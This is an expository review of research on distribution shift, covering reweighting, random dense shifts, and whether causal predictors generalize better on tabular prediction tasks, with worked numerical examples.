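To generalize a result to a new population, researchers usually reweight for covariates and assume that the distribution of outcomes given those covariates stays the same. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tests this assumption on two multi-site projects. Many Labs 1 repeated known psychology experiments, and in the Pipeline Project outside laboratories repeated one laboratory's findings before publication. Because the teams planned these projects together, publication bias is much less of a concern than with single pairs of studies. The data comprise 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses.

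The test takes two sites that studied the same hypothesis and treats one as the source and the other as the target. It uses the source's full data and the target's covariates to compute a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the target's estimated effect 95% of the time. It repeats this for all pairs of sites and counts how often the interval contains the estimated effect.

Intervals that assume no shift contained the target's estimate less than 95% of the time, which confirms that the sites differ by more than chance. Intervals that adjust for covariate shift, by either of two standard methods, also had coverage below 95%. Reweighting didn't reliably bring the source's estimate closer to the target's either. *Beyond Reweighting* plots the coverage for each hypothesis against the 95% line but gives no exact figures in its text, so the size of the shortfall is hard to determine precisely.

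### Putting both shifts on the same scale

The results so far are further evidence against reweighting. But *Beyond Reweighting* makes the new claim that the covariate shift is still useful as a measure of how large the remaining shift could be.

Let φ be a quantity recorded for each participant whose average is the effect, such as the gain in a test score. Let g(x) be the average of φ in the source among people with covariates x. The change in the effect splits in the familiar way:

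E₁[φ] − E₀[φ] = (E₁[g(X)] − E₀[g(X)]) + E₁[φ − g(X)]

The sizes of the covariate and outcome terms depend on how strongly X predicts φ. Suppose the covariates explain 4% of the variance of φ. The standard deviations of g(X) and of the unexplained remainder are then 0.20 and 0.98 times that of φ. If a disturbance moves the average of every variable by the same fraction of that variable's standard deviation, the covariate term will be about a fifth of the outcome term, even though both parts of the distribution changed equally. A small covariate term may therefore mean only that the covariates predict φ poorly.

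For that reason, *Beyond Reweighting* divides each shift by a standard deviation. The measure for the outcome-conditional shift, which it calls conditional shift, is

E₁[φ − g(X)] / sd₀(φ − g(X))

and the measure for the covariate shift, with L covariates, is

t = √[(1/L) Σ (E₁[Xₗ] − E₀[Xₗ])² / Var₀(Xₗ)]

This second formula averages the squared shifts of the individual covariates regardless of how well they predict φ, which makes it more stable to estimate.

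In the lender example, which shift looks larger depends on the scale. With φ as the model's error, the covariate term was 0.06 and the outcome term 0.10, so the outcome seemed to have shifted more. The share of self-employed borrowers rose from 0.2 to 0.5, and self-employment has a standard deviation of 0.4 in the source, so t = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The standard deviation of the error around its group average is 0.338, so the outcome measure is 0.10/0.338 = 0.30. On the standardised scale, the covariate shift is two and a half times as large as the outcome shift.

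Across pairs of sites, the covariate measure was usually larger than the size of the outcome measure, and the two tended to increase together. This pattern doesn't appear with unscaled terms, which is why the result is consistent with the earlier decompositions, in which the covariates explained little. In the prediction tasks where outcome-conditional shift accounted for most of the large drops in accuracy, the shares measure how much each kind of shift contributed to the loss. Unscaled terms are right for that purpose, but they don't show that P(Y | X) changed by more than P(X) in a standardised sense.

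### An interval from the covariates alone

If the covariate measure bounds the outcome measure, the analyst can build an interval without any target outcomes. The interval is centered on the reweighted source estimate and extends t × sd₀(φ − g(X)) on either side.

For the lender, this gives 0.20 ± 0.75 × 0.338, or roughly −0.05 to 0.45. This interval contains the true error rate in the new region, 0.30, but is too wide to be of much use because the mix of borrowers changed so much. Replication sites differ less. With four covariates that differ by 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05 standard deviations, t is 0.117. If a reading programme has a reweighted effect of 0.50 points and a remaining standard deviation of 2 points, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.73.

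In the two projects, these intervals had high coverage. They were also shorter than intervals from a worst-case method, even though *Beyond Reweighting* tuned that method with outcomes an analyst would not have. A second version replaces the factor of one in front of t with a range learned from other hypotheses tested at the same sites. Its intervals were much shorter and had close to 95% coverage, which suggests that the ratio between the two measures is fairly stable across hypotheses. However, this version requires earlier experiments at both sites, which most analysts don't have.

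### The random, dense shift model

*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) offers a model in which changes in participants' ages and political views indicate how much an unrecorded influence has changed. Most methods assume a sparse shift, in which one part of the distribution changes, perhaps a lot, and the rest stays fixed. Covariate shift with constant P(Y | X) is one example, and the graph-based attributions for hospitals also work best when only a few parts have changed. The paper instead models a dense shift, which is the sum of many small, random changes that affect every part of the distribution.

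In the model, one divides a reference distribution of all variables, recorded or not, into m pieces of equal probability. Each piece gets an independent positive random weight W, and the weights are rescaled so that the total probability is still one. The reference plays the part of the target, and each dataset is a sample from a distribution disturbed in this way. For any function φ of the data with finite variance, the central formula for one dataset is

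√m (Ê[φ] − E_ref[φ]) → N(0, Σ × Var_ref(φ)), with Σ = Var(W) / E[W]²

where Ê is the dataset's average. The formula assumes that the sample is much larger than m, so that ordinary sampling error is negligible. The quantity δ = √(Σ/m) is then the typical movement of any average, in units of its own standard deviation. It is the same for age, for income and for a variable nobody wrote down. This is why the shifts in a few recorded covariates can reveal the strength of the disturbance everywhere.

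The equivalent theorem in *Beyond Reweighting* has E[W²] where its proof uses the variance of W. The variance must be right, since equal weights leave the distribution unchanged and have zero variance.

Suppose there are 100 pieces and the weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so that δ is 0.05. With 1,000 people at each of two sites, the variance of the difference between their averages, in standardised units, is 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 + 0.05² = 0.0045, but an analyst who allows only for sampling error uses 0.002. The nominal 95% interval then has coverage of about 81%. With 10,000 people at each site, coverage falls to about 41%, because more data narrow the interval without reducing the disturbance.

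The model also gives the random change in an outcome rate. For a group A, the variance of the change in the average of Y is

δ² × Var(Y | X in A) / P(X in A)

so outcomes move more in small groups and where the covariates leave more unexplained. With δ = 0.05, a default rate of 30% in a group that makes up a fifth of the borrowers would typically move by about 5 points, and a rate of 10% among the remaining four fifths by about 1.7.

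### Evidence from tissues and from states

Jeong and Rothenhäusler look for dense shifts in gene activity across 44 human tissues from 450 donors. They picked 1,000 pairs of genes at random and computed how strongly the two genes in each pair vary together in each tissue. Plotted against each other, the values from some tissues fall close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.71 in one case, while those from others show no relation, with an R² of 0.02. The model predicts such lines when two datasets have correlated disturbances. They also approximated the brain cortex by a weighted combination of four other tissues. The neighbouring frontal cortex got a weight of 0.78, the cerebellum 0.17, and two fat tissues 0.05 and zero.

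The weights suggest how to train a model on several sources. If β is the list of weights and Σ is now the matrix of the datasets' variances and covariances, the expected excess loss in the target is proportional to β′Σβ. For two sources whose independent disturbances have variances 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80, slightly lower than the variance of 1 from using the closer source alone. One can estimate the weights without target outcomes by finding the combination of sources whose covariate averages come closest to the target's.

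They tried this on the census income data that Liu and colleagues also used, this time predicting the logarithm of income. The training data start with a limited sample of Californians and then gain more and more people from Puerto Rico, and the targets are the other 49 states. Three versions of XGBoost weight the data differently:

- One gives every person the same weight.
- One weights each person by a domain classifier, as for covariate shift.
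- One gives each of the two places a single weight, chosen so that the mix of about 500 occupations matches the target's.

When the target was Washington, adding Puerto Rican data steadily raised the error of the first two versions, while the third gave Puerto Rico a weight near zero and avoided most of the increase. When the target was Texas, a little Puerto Rican data lowered the error of all three, but adding more raised the error of the first two. The other states followed one of these patterns. Weighting individuals fails here, presumably because it ignores the outcome-conditional shift between Puerto Rico and the mainland.

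The method passes a test on a prediction task with a known large outcome-conditional shift. But the experiment shows only that occupations help identify which of two sources is more like a third place. It doesn't test whether the covariate shift between California and Puerto Rico predicts the size of the outcome-conditional shift between them.

### Whether the rule carries over to prediction tasks

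*Beyond Reweighting* limits its claim to natural variation inside the range of the source data, and excludes deliberate changes of population, because its model assumes that disturbances have no preferred direction. Recruiting only people under 25 changes the age distribution a great deal but may leave P(Y | X) alone, in which case the interval would be far too wide. A changed questionnaire is more dangerous because it can change P(Y | X) with little change in X, which makes the interval too narrow. If the lender's mix of borrowers had stayed at 80% and 20% while both default rates rose by half, t would be zero and the interval would shrink to the single value 0.14, but the actual error rate would be 0.21.

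Many outcome shifts in prediction tasks look like this second case. An insurance law, a faulty database join or a nationwide recession changes particular relations between the covariates and the outcome, and there is no reason to expect the covariates to shift by a matching amount.

California and Puerto Rico give a crude check. The share of people who earn less than $50,000 differs between them by 0.62 standard deviations. The shares of white and non-white men and women differ by at most about 0.07 standard deviations, for a group that makes up a quarter of the population. Under a random, dense shift, these two differences should be similar in size. Other covariates, such as place of birth, surely differ more, so t, and whether the rule holds, depends heavily on which columns the analyst includes. This makes the rule a weak basis for an interval.

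Experiments also have an advantage that prediction tasks lack. Much of the variation in φ comes from random treatment assignment, which the experimenters control in the same way at every site. The disturbance therefore acts on only part of φ, which makes the outcome measure smaller than t. In a prediction task nothing is randomized, so the disturbance can act on the whole loss. With large samples and many unrelated covariates, t would settle near δ, while the outcome measure would be δ times a standard normal variable. It would stay within t only about 68% of the time, even if the model were exactly right. Doubling the width of the interval would raise this to about 95%, but that coverage would not be guaranteed under a shift that is not random and dense.

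## Sixteen tabular tasks: whether the invariance behind causal predictors holds

The random, dense shift model assumes that every part of a distribution changes a little. Causal approaches to prediction assume that one part doesn't change at all. For example, smoking damages lungs in the same way in every hospital, however many smokers the hospital treats. A model that predicts an outcome from its causal parents, the variables that directly cause it, should then remain valid everywhere.

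### The assumptions, and what follows from them

Write PA for the causal parents of Y. Invariance means that P(Y | PA) is the same in source and target, and it follows from these assumptions:

- Every parent of Y is among the recorded covariates. Anything else that affects Y amounts to noise, which is unrelated to the parents and has the same distribution everywhere.
- The domains differ only by interventions on variables other than Y. An intervention changes how a variable gets its value, as when a new referral rule brings a hospital older patients. Selecting cases by their outcome would violate this assumption.
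- The mechanism for Y, the rule by which the parents and the noise produce it, is fixed.

Suppose a model f uses only the parents, and let ℓ be the loss. Its conditional risk is then the same in both populations:

R₀(pa) = Σ P₀(y | pa) ℓ(f(pa), y) = Σ P₁(y | pa) ℓ(f(pa), y) = R₁(pa)

The sums run over the values of y. The outcome term averages R₁ − R₀, which is zero for every value of the parents. The term is therefore zero whatever distribution of the parents the analyst averages over, and whether the covariate distribution or the outcome conditional changes first. Any drop in the model's performance is due to covariate shift and equals E₁[R₀(PA)] − E₀[R₀(PA)].

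A causal predictor can therefore still lose accuracy if cases that are hard to predict become more common. It also need not be the best predictor for any particular target. The theoretical guarantee is that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error across targets when interventions on the covariates can be arbitrarily strong.

### An effect of the outcome whose link to it changes

Many covariates are effects of the outcome, and their relation to it can change while the causal mechanism stays fixed. Suppose a model uses patients' records to infer whether they have a lung disease. Its inputs are smoking, which causes the disease, and an inhaler prescription, which results from it. At two hospitals, 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the disease, but smokers make up 20% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second. At the first, 90% of patients with the disease and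 10% of the others have an inhaler. At the second, doctors have started prescribing tablets instead, so only 50% of patients with the disease have an inhaler.

The probability of disease given smoking alone is the same at both hospitals, but the probability given both smoking and inhaler use differs. Among smokers without an inhaler, it is 14% at one hospital and 45% at the other.

The best model that uses only smoking predicts disease for every smoker, and its error rate is 0.24 at the first hospital and 0.30 at the second. The best model at the first hospital that uses both covariates predicts disease for everyone with an inhaler, and its error rate rises from 0.10 there to 0.26 at the second. The table splits each rise into covariate shift and outcome-conditional shift, changing the mix of patients first.

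| Covariates the model uses | Covariates the analyst splits on | Covariate term | Outcome term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking | Smoking | 0.060 | 0 |
| Smoking | Smoking and inhaler | 0.128 | −0.068 |
| Smoking and inhaler | Smoking and inhaler | −0.002 | 0.162 |
| Smoking and inhaler | Smoking | 0 | 0.160 |

If we apply the usual decomposition to the model with both covariates, it attributes the entire drop to outcome-conditional shift, even though invariance holds exactly. Outcome-conditional shift also dominates most large drops in WhyShift, but that doesn't refute invariance, because those decompositions condition on all the covariates.

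Restricting both the model and the split to the causal parents tests the invariance directly. If the model also uses the inhaler, a split on smoking puts the change in prescribing into the outcome term, just as splitting the satellite images on region put every change within a region into that term. If the model uses only smoking but the analyst splits on both covariates, the outcome term is negative, because the inhaler's link to the disease has changed.

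A zero outcome term is still weak evidence of invariance, since gains and losses can cancel. Oda's pair of classifiers is a more sensitive test when given the parents in place of X. If adding the outcome to the parents doesn't improve predictions of a patient's hospital, P(Y | PA) is the same at both hospitals, as it is here.

The WhyShift results still count somewhat against invariance among recorded causes. In the income task, schooling, occupation and hours of work are mostly causes of income, so a change in how income affects the features is unlikely to explain the drop in performance between California and Puerto Rico. A missing cause, such as English proficiency, or a different wage level is more plausible, and either would violate the assumptions.

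### Causal features against all features

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared the two kinds of model on 16 tasks, 14 from TableShift and the others from surveys of medical spending and household income. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort each task's features. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Their wider "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may also affect. They labelled features that are clearly effects of the outcome anti-causal.

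For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The causal sets contain only 4 of 23 features for income, 8 of 54 for voting and 5 of 7,491 for death in intensive care.

On all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy in both source and target, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features likewise beat those using only the strictly causal ones. On seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. The all-feature models lost significantly less accuracy from source to target than the causal models on seven tasks. The causal models lost less on only one task, death in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome.

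The results for anti-causal features are more surprising. Nastl and Hardt identified such features in five tasks. Models that used only these features did extremely badly in the target domain on two tasks, so some links between outcome and effect must have been unstable. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the target domain on all five tasks.

This is good evidence that someone working on one of these tasks should use all the features. It is much weaker evidence about invariance, because the same result can occur when invariance holds. At the second hospital, the model that uses both smoking and inhalers has an error rate of 0.26, against 0.30 for the causal model, which uses only smoking. It is still more accurate there, although its accuracy drops more than twice as much. The causal model is more accurate only if fewer than 40% of patients with the disease have an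 inhaler. At 20%, the model that uses both would have an error rate of 0.38.

Without any shift, parents alone are usually not the best set of features. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that contains all the table's information about Y. It consists of Y's parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. Leaving out a member causes a loss of accuracy that more data cannot repair, while adding a useless column only adds estimation noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. In a linear regression with n cases, each useless column adds about σ²/n to the squared error, where σ² is the noise variance, so 50 useless columns with 1,000 cases add about 5% of σ².

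In simulations with 3,450 tasks, Wan and colleagues gave models either every column or only the true boundary. The restriction cut the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a simple linear method, but by only 4% for XGBoost. A tree ensemble therefore loses little when given every column, while one restricted to the outcome's causal parents loses any information in the outcome's effects. Because the simulated source and target follow the same causal graph, these results show how much accuracy causal predictors give up from the start, not how stable they are.

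Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but dispute that its assumptions are realistic. To explain why using all features works, they argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on X, which is pure covariate shift. It can fail if the weights can also depend on Y, because any two populations with the same kinds of cases, and the same possible outcomes for each kind, are then reweightings of each other.

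### Concept shift measured feature by feature

After finishing these experiments, Nastl and Hardt also measured the shifts themselves. An appendix gives one figure for covariate shift, one for concept shift and one for label shift in each task, using measures adapted from TableShift. The concept shift measure, the Fréchet dataset distance, works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on labelled cases from the source.
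2. Pass cases from the source and the target through the network, and record the activations in one of its inner layers.
3. Calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations in each population, and compute the distance

|μ₀ − μ₁|² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁ − 2(Σ₀Σ₁)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two populations have the same means and covariances. For a single variable with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, it reduces to (μ₀ − μ₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)².

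None of these steps uses target labels, so the distance would be the same if every outcome in the target were reversed. In the lender's example, the distance would be zero if both default rates had risen and the mix of borrowers had stayed the same, and it would generally be positive if only the mix had changed. Despite its name, the measure detects changes in P(X) that the network responds to and can't detect a change in P(Y | X).

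The published figures fit this reading. The 16 tasks rank in much the same order by covariate shift as by concept shift, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Childhood lead exposure has the lowest value on both measures, and the two intensive-care tasks from the same hospital database have the highest, in the tens of billions on both.

For the 12 tasks with fewer than 100 features, Nastl and Hardt also present bar charts of concept shift for each feature. They say the code is based on an unpublished script by Gardner and colleagues, but don't explain how it calculates concept shift for a single feature. The bars can't be shares of the task's total, because the total for hypertension is 0.04 and the scale of its bar chart reaches 60,000.

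The bar heights may partly reflect the columns' units. The poverty chart, whose columns include household income in dollars, has a scale up to 200 million, about the square of a $14,000 difference between two means. The childhood lead chart, whose columns include age in years and education level, has a scale up to only 3. If units do affect the heights, a column could have the tallest bar in its chart because the survey records it in small units.

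Even an accurate measure of how P(Y | one feature) changed would not settle whether invariance holds, because invariance concerns the distribution of Y given all its causal parents together. The default rate among the lender's self-employed borrowers rose only because more of their businesses were new. P(default | employment status) would therefore show a large shift even if employment status and business age were the only causes of default and invariance held.

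A per-feature measure can also miss a real change in the mechanism. Suppose Y has two independent causes, each present in half of all cases. In the source, Y occurs in 80% of cases with both causes or neither, and in 20% of cases with exactly one. In the target, these two rates are swapped. Whether or not a given cause is present, Y occurs in 50% of cases in both populations, so a per-feature measure would detect no change.

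### The reply: mislabelled causes or missing ones

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, used the bar charts to argue that the 16 tasks don't count against causal theory. They took the three tasks where all-feature models had the largest advantage (income, public health insurance and voting) and coloured each bar by its feature's label. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal had the tallest bars, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age, difficulty seeing, cognitive difficulty and personal income in the insurance task. Many of the other features hardly shifted.

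Machlanski and colleagues argue that true causal mechanisms should be stable, so shifts this large mean that the causal labels are wrong or that there are unmeasured confounders (unrecorded factors that affect both a feature and the outcome). They attribute the success of all-feature models to the stable non-causal features, and they criticise Nastl and Hardt for calling features causal without first checking that they were stable.

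If the bars showed real changes in P(Y | PA), at least one assumption would have to be false, so the first step of this argument would be right. But the list of explanations omits the possibility that the mechanism itself may differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt favour this explanation and point out that social scientists seldom expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

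The features with the tallest bars make it doubtful that the charts show changed relations with the outcome. In the insurance task, the source contains only people without a disability and the target only people with one. The census survey derives disability status from questions about difficulties such as seeing and concentrating, so nobody in the source should report these difficulties. The columns for seeing and concentrating shift because of how TableShift defined the domains, which is a covariate shift. We can't compare the insurance rate of people who have difficulty seeing between source and target, because the source has no such people.

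Place of birth in the income task has a similar problem. The target is New England and the source is the rest of the country, and people living in New England are much more likely than people elsewhere to have been born there. Birthplaces would therefore differ between source and target even if birthplace had the same relation to income everywhere.

The charts are therefore poor evidence that the features labelled causal had unstable links to the outcome, or that the other features had stable ones. The experiments with anti-causal features are better evidence on the second claim, and their results are mixed. Checking stability before labelling features as causal would also have changed the question, because a feature that passes the check is stable whether or not it is a cause. For a new target, the check also requires outcome labels, which causal predictors are supposed to do without.

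The same study includes a simulation in which a causal predictor wins. The data follow the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed coefficients, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. Machlanski and colleagues fit one linear regression to x alone and another to x and r, and test both with s = 1 and with s = −1. The regression with all features does better when s = 1, and the regression with only x does better when s = −1.

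If r is independent of x and averages zero, the size of the effect depends on v, the variance of b·r. With enough training data, the regression on x has a squared error of 1 + s²v, and the regression on all features has 1 + (1 − s)²v. For v = 1, the errors are 2 and 1 without the shift, and 2 and 5 after the reversal. The regression on x, which is the causal predictor, has the lower error only when s is below one half, meaning that the link between r and y has lost more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues acknowledge that a small shift may not be enough to remove the advantage of a non-causal predictor.

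The equation is an odd choice because r appears in the rule that generates y. If it is read as a causal model, r is a cause of y and s is a change in the mechanism. The simulation would then show a predictor that omits some causes beating one that includes them all, which is nearly the opposite of the intended lesson. Having y generate r, just as the lung disease leads to an inhaler, would have avoided the ambiguity. Still, the simulation shows that a stable set of features can predict better after a large enough shift, which neither side disputes.

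### Why the sixteen tasks are a hard place to test invariance

Several of the tasks seem to violate the assumptions by design. The unemployment models are trained on people with at least a high school diploma and tested on people without one, but education is not among their features. If education affects unemployment, the features omit a cause whose value is different for everyone in the target, so P(Y | recorded causes) will probably change even if the mechanism doesn't. Adding education as a feature wouldn't help, because the two populations' features would then no longer overlap. The same problem applies to hypertension, where the domains are split by body mass index, and to lead exposure, where they are split by poverty.

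The sepsis task splits patients by how long they have been in intensive care. Sepsis may prolong their stay, in which case the split partly selects on the outcome. The three tasks that split domains by region (food stamps, income and voting) are better tests of invariance. But American states administer food stamps, so the mechanism that determines who receives them may also differ between regions.

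Nastl and Hardt trained models on 500 random subsets of features for each task, and hardly any did significantly better in the target than models with all features. The few exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a pupil's next answer is correct, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests. This is odd because the skill clearly affects whether the pupil answers correctly, making it one of the most certain causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt offer no explanation, but perhaps schools differ in how well they teach each skill, which would make teaching quality a missing cause.

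They also ran invariant causal prediction, which tests invariance directly. For each subset of features, it checks whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all source domains, and it returns the features that belong to every subset that passes. It returned features for only one of six tasks. An empty result is hard to interpret, though. If the source domains are too similar, many subsets pass and may have no feature in common. If no subset passes, then either the true parents are not stable or some of them are missing. Counting how often every subset failed would help distinguish these cases.

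There seems to be no published measurement of how much P(Y | PA) changes in these tasks. The existing feature labels could be used to measure it, by fitting a model to only the causal features in each regional task and splitting its performance drop into covariate and outcome terms. Because the labels are only expert guesses, a large outcome term could mean that a cause was missing, a label was wrong or the mechanism had changed. A term close to zero would be more informative, especially if Oda's classifiers also found no difference.

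### Using causal knowledge without being sure of it

More recent theoretical work allows for uncertainty about which features are stable. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, call a set of features invariant if the distribution of Y given that set is the same in source and target. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms, and the two populations have different skin tones. The appearance of one group of symptoms varies with skin tone, and that of the other may or may not. The causes form an invariant set. If skin tone doesn't affect the second group of symptoms, adding it to the causes gives another invariant set, which may predict better than the causes alone.

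So the parents of Y are only one of the stable sets, and often not the most useful. If Y and the features have no unrecorded common causes, the best stable set contains every feature except the effects of Y whose mechanisms changed and anything downstream of those effects. In the inhaler example, this set contains only smoking. Finding it requires knowing which mechanisms changed, which can't be determined from any amount of source data alone. Kostin and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why invariant predictors often do worse than ordinary models on realistic benchmarks. The other is that even a correctly identified stable set may predict Y weakly.

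They therefore train one model on the source for each plausible set, and use a small labelled sample from the target to choose among them. Their procedure first discards any model that is too far from one fitted to the target sample alone, then repeatedly combines the remaining models and discards those too far from the combination. For linear regression, they prove that this works if the best model's squared error is lower than the others' by at least about log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidate sets and n the number of labelled target cases. If the margin is smaller, no method can reliably pick the better model.

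With 16 candidate sets, for example, log(M)/n is about 0.03 for 100 labelled cases and 0.003 for 1,000, though the formula omits a constant. Larger changes in the mechanisms generally produce larger margins, so causal knowledge helps most after a severe shift. The procedure chooses whichever set predicts best in one target, so its choice is not evidence that the features in that set cause Y or that the model would remain accurate in a third population.
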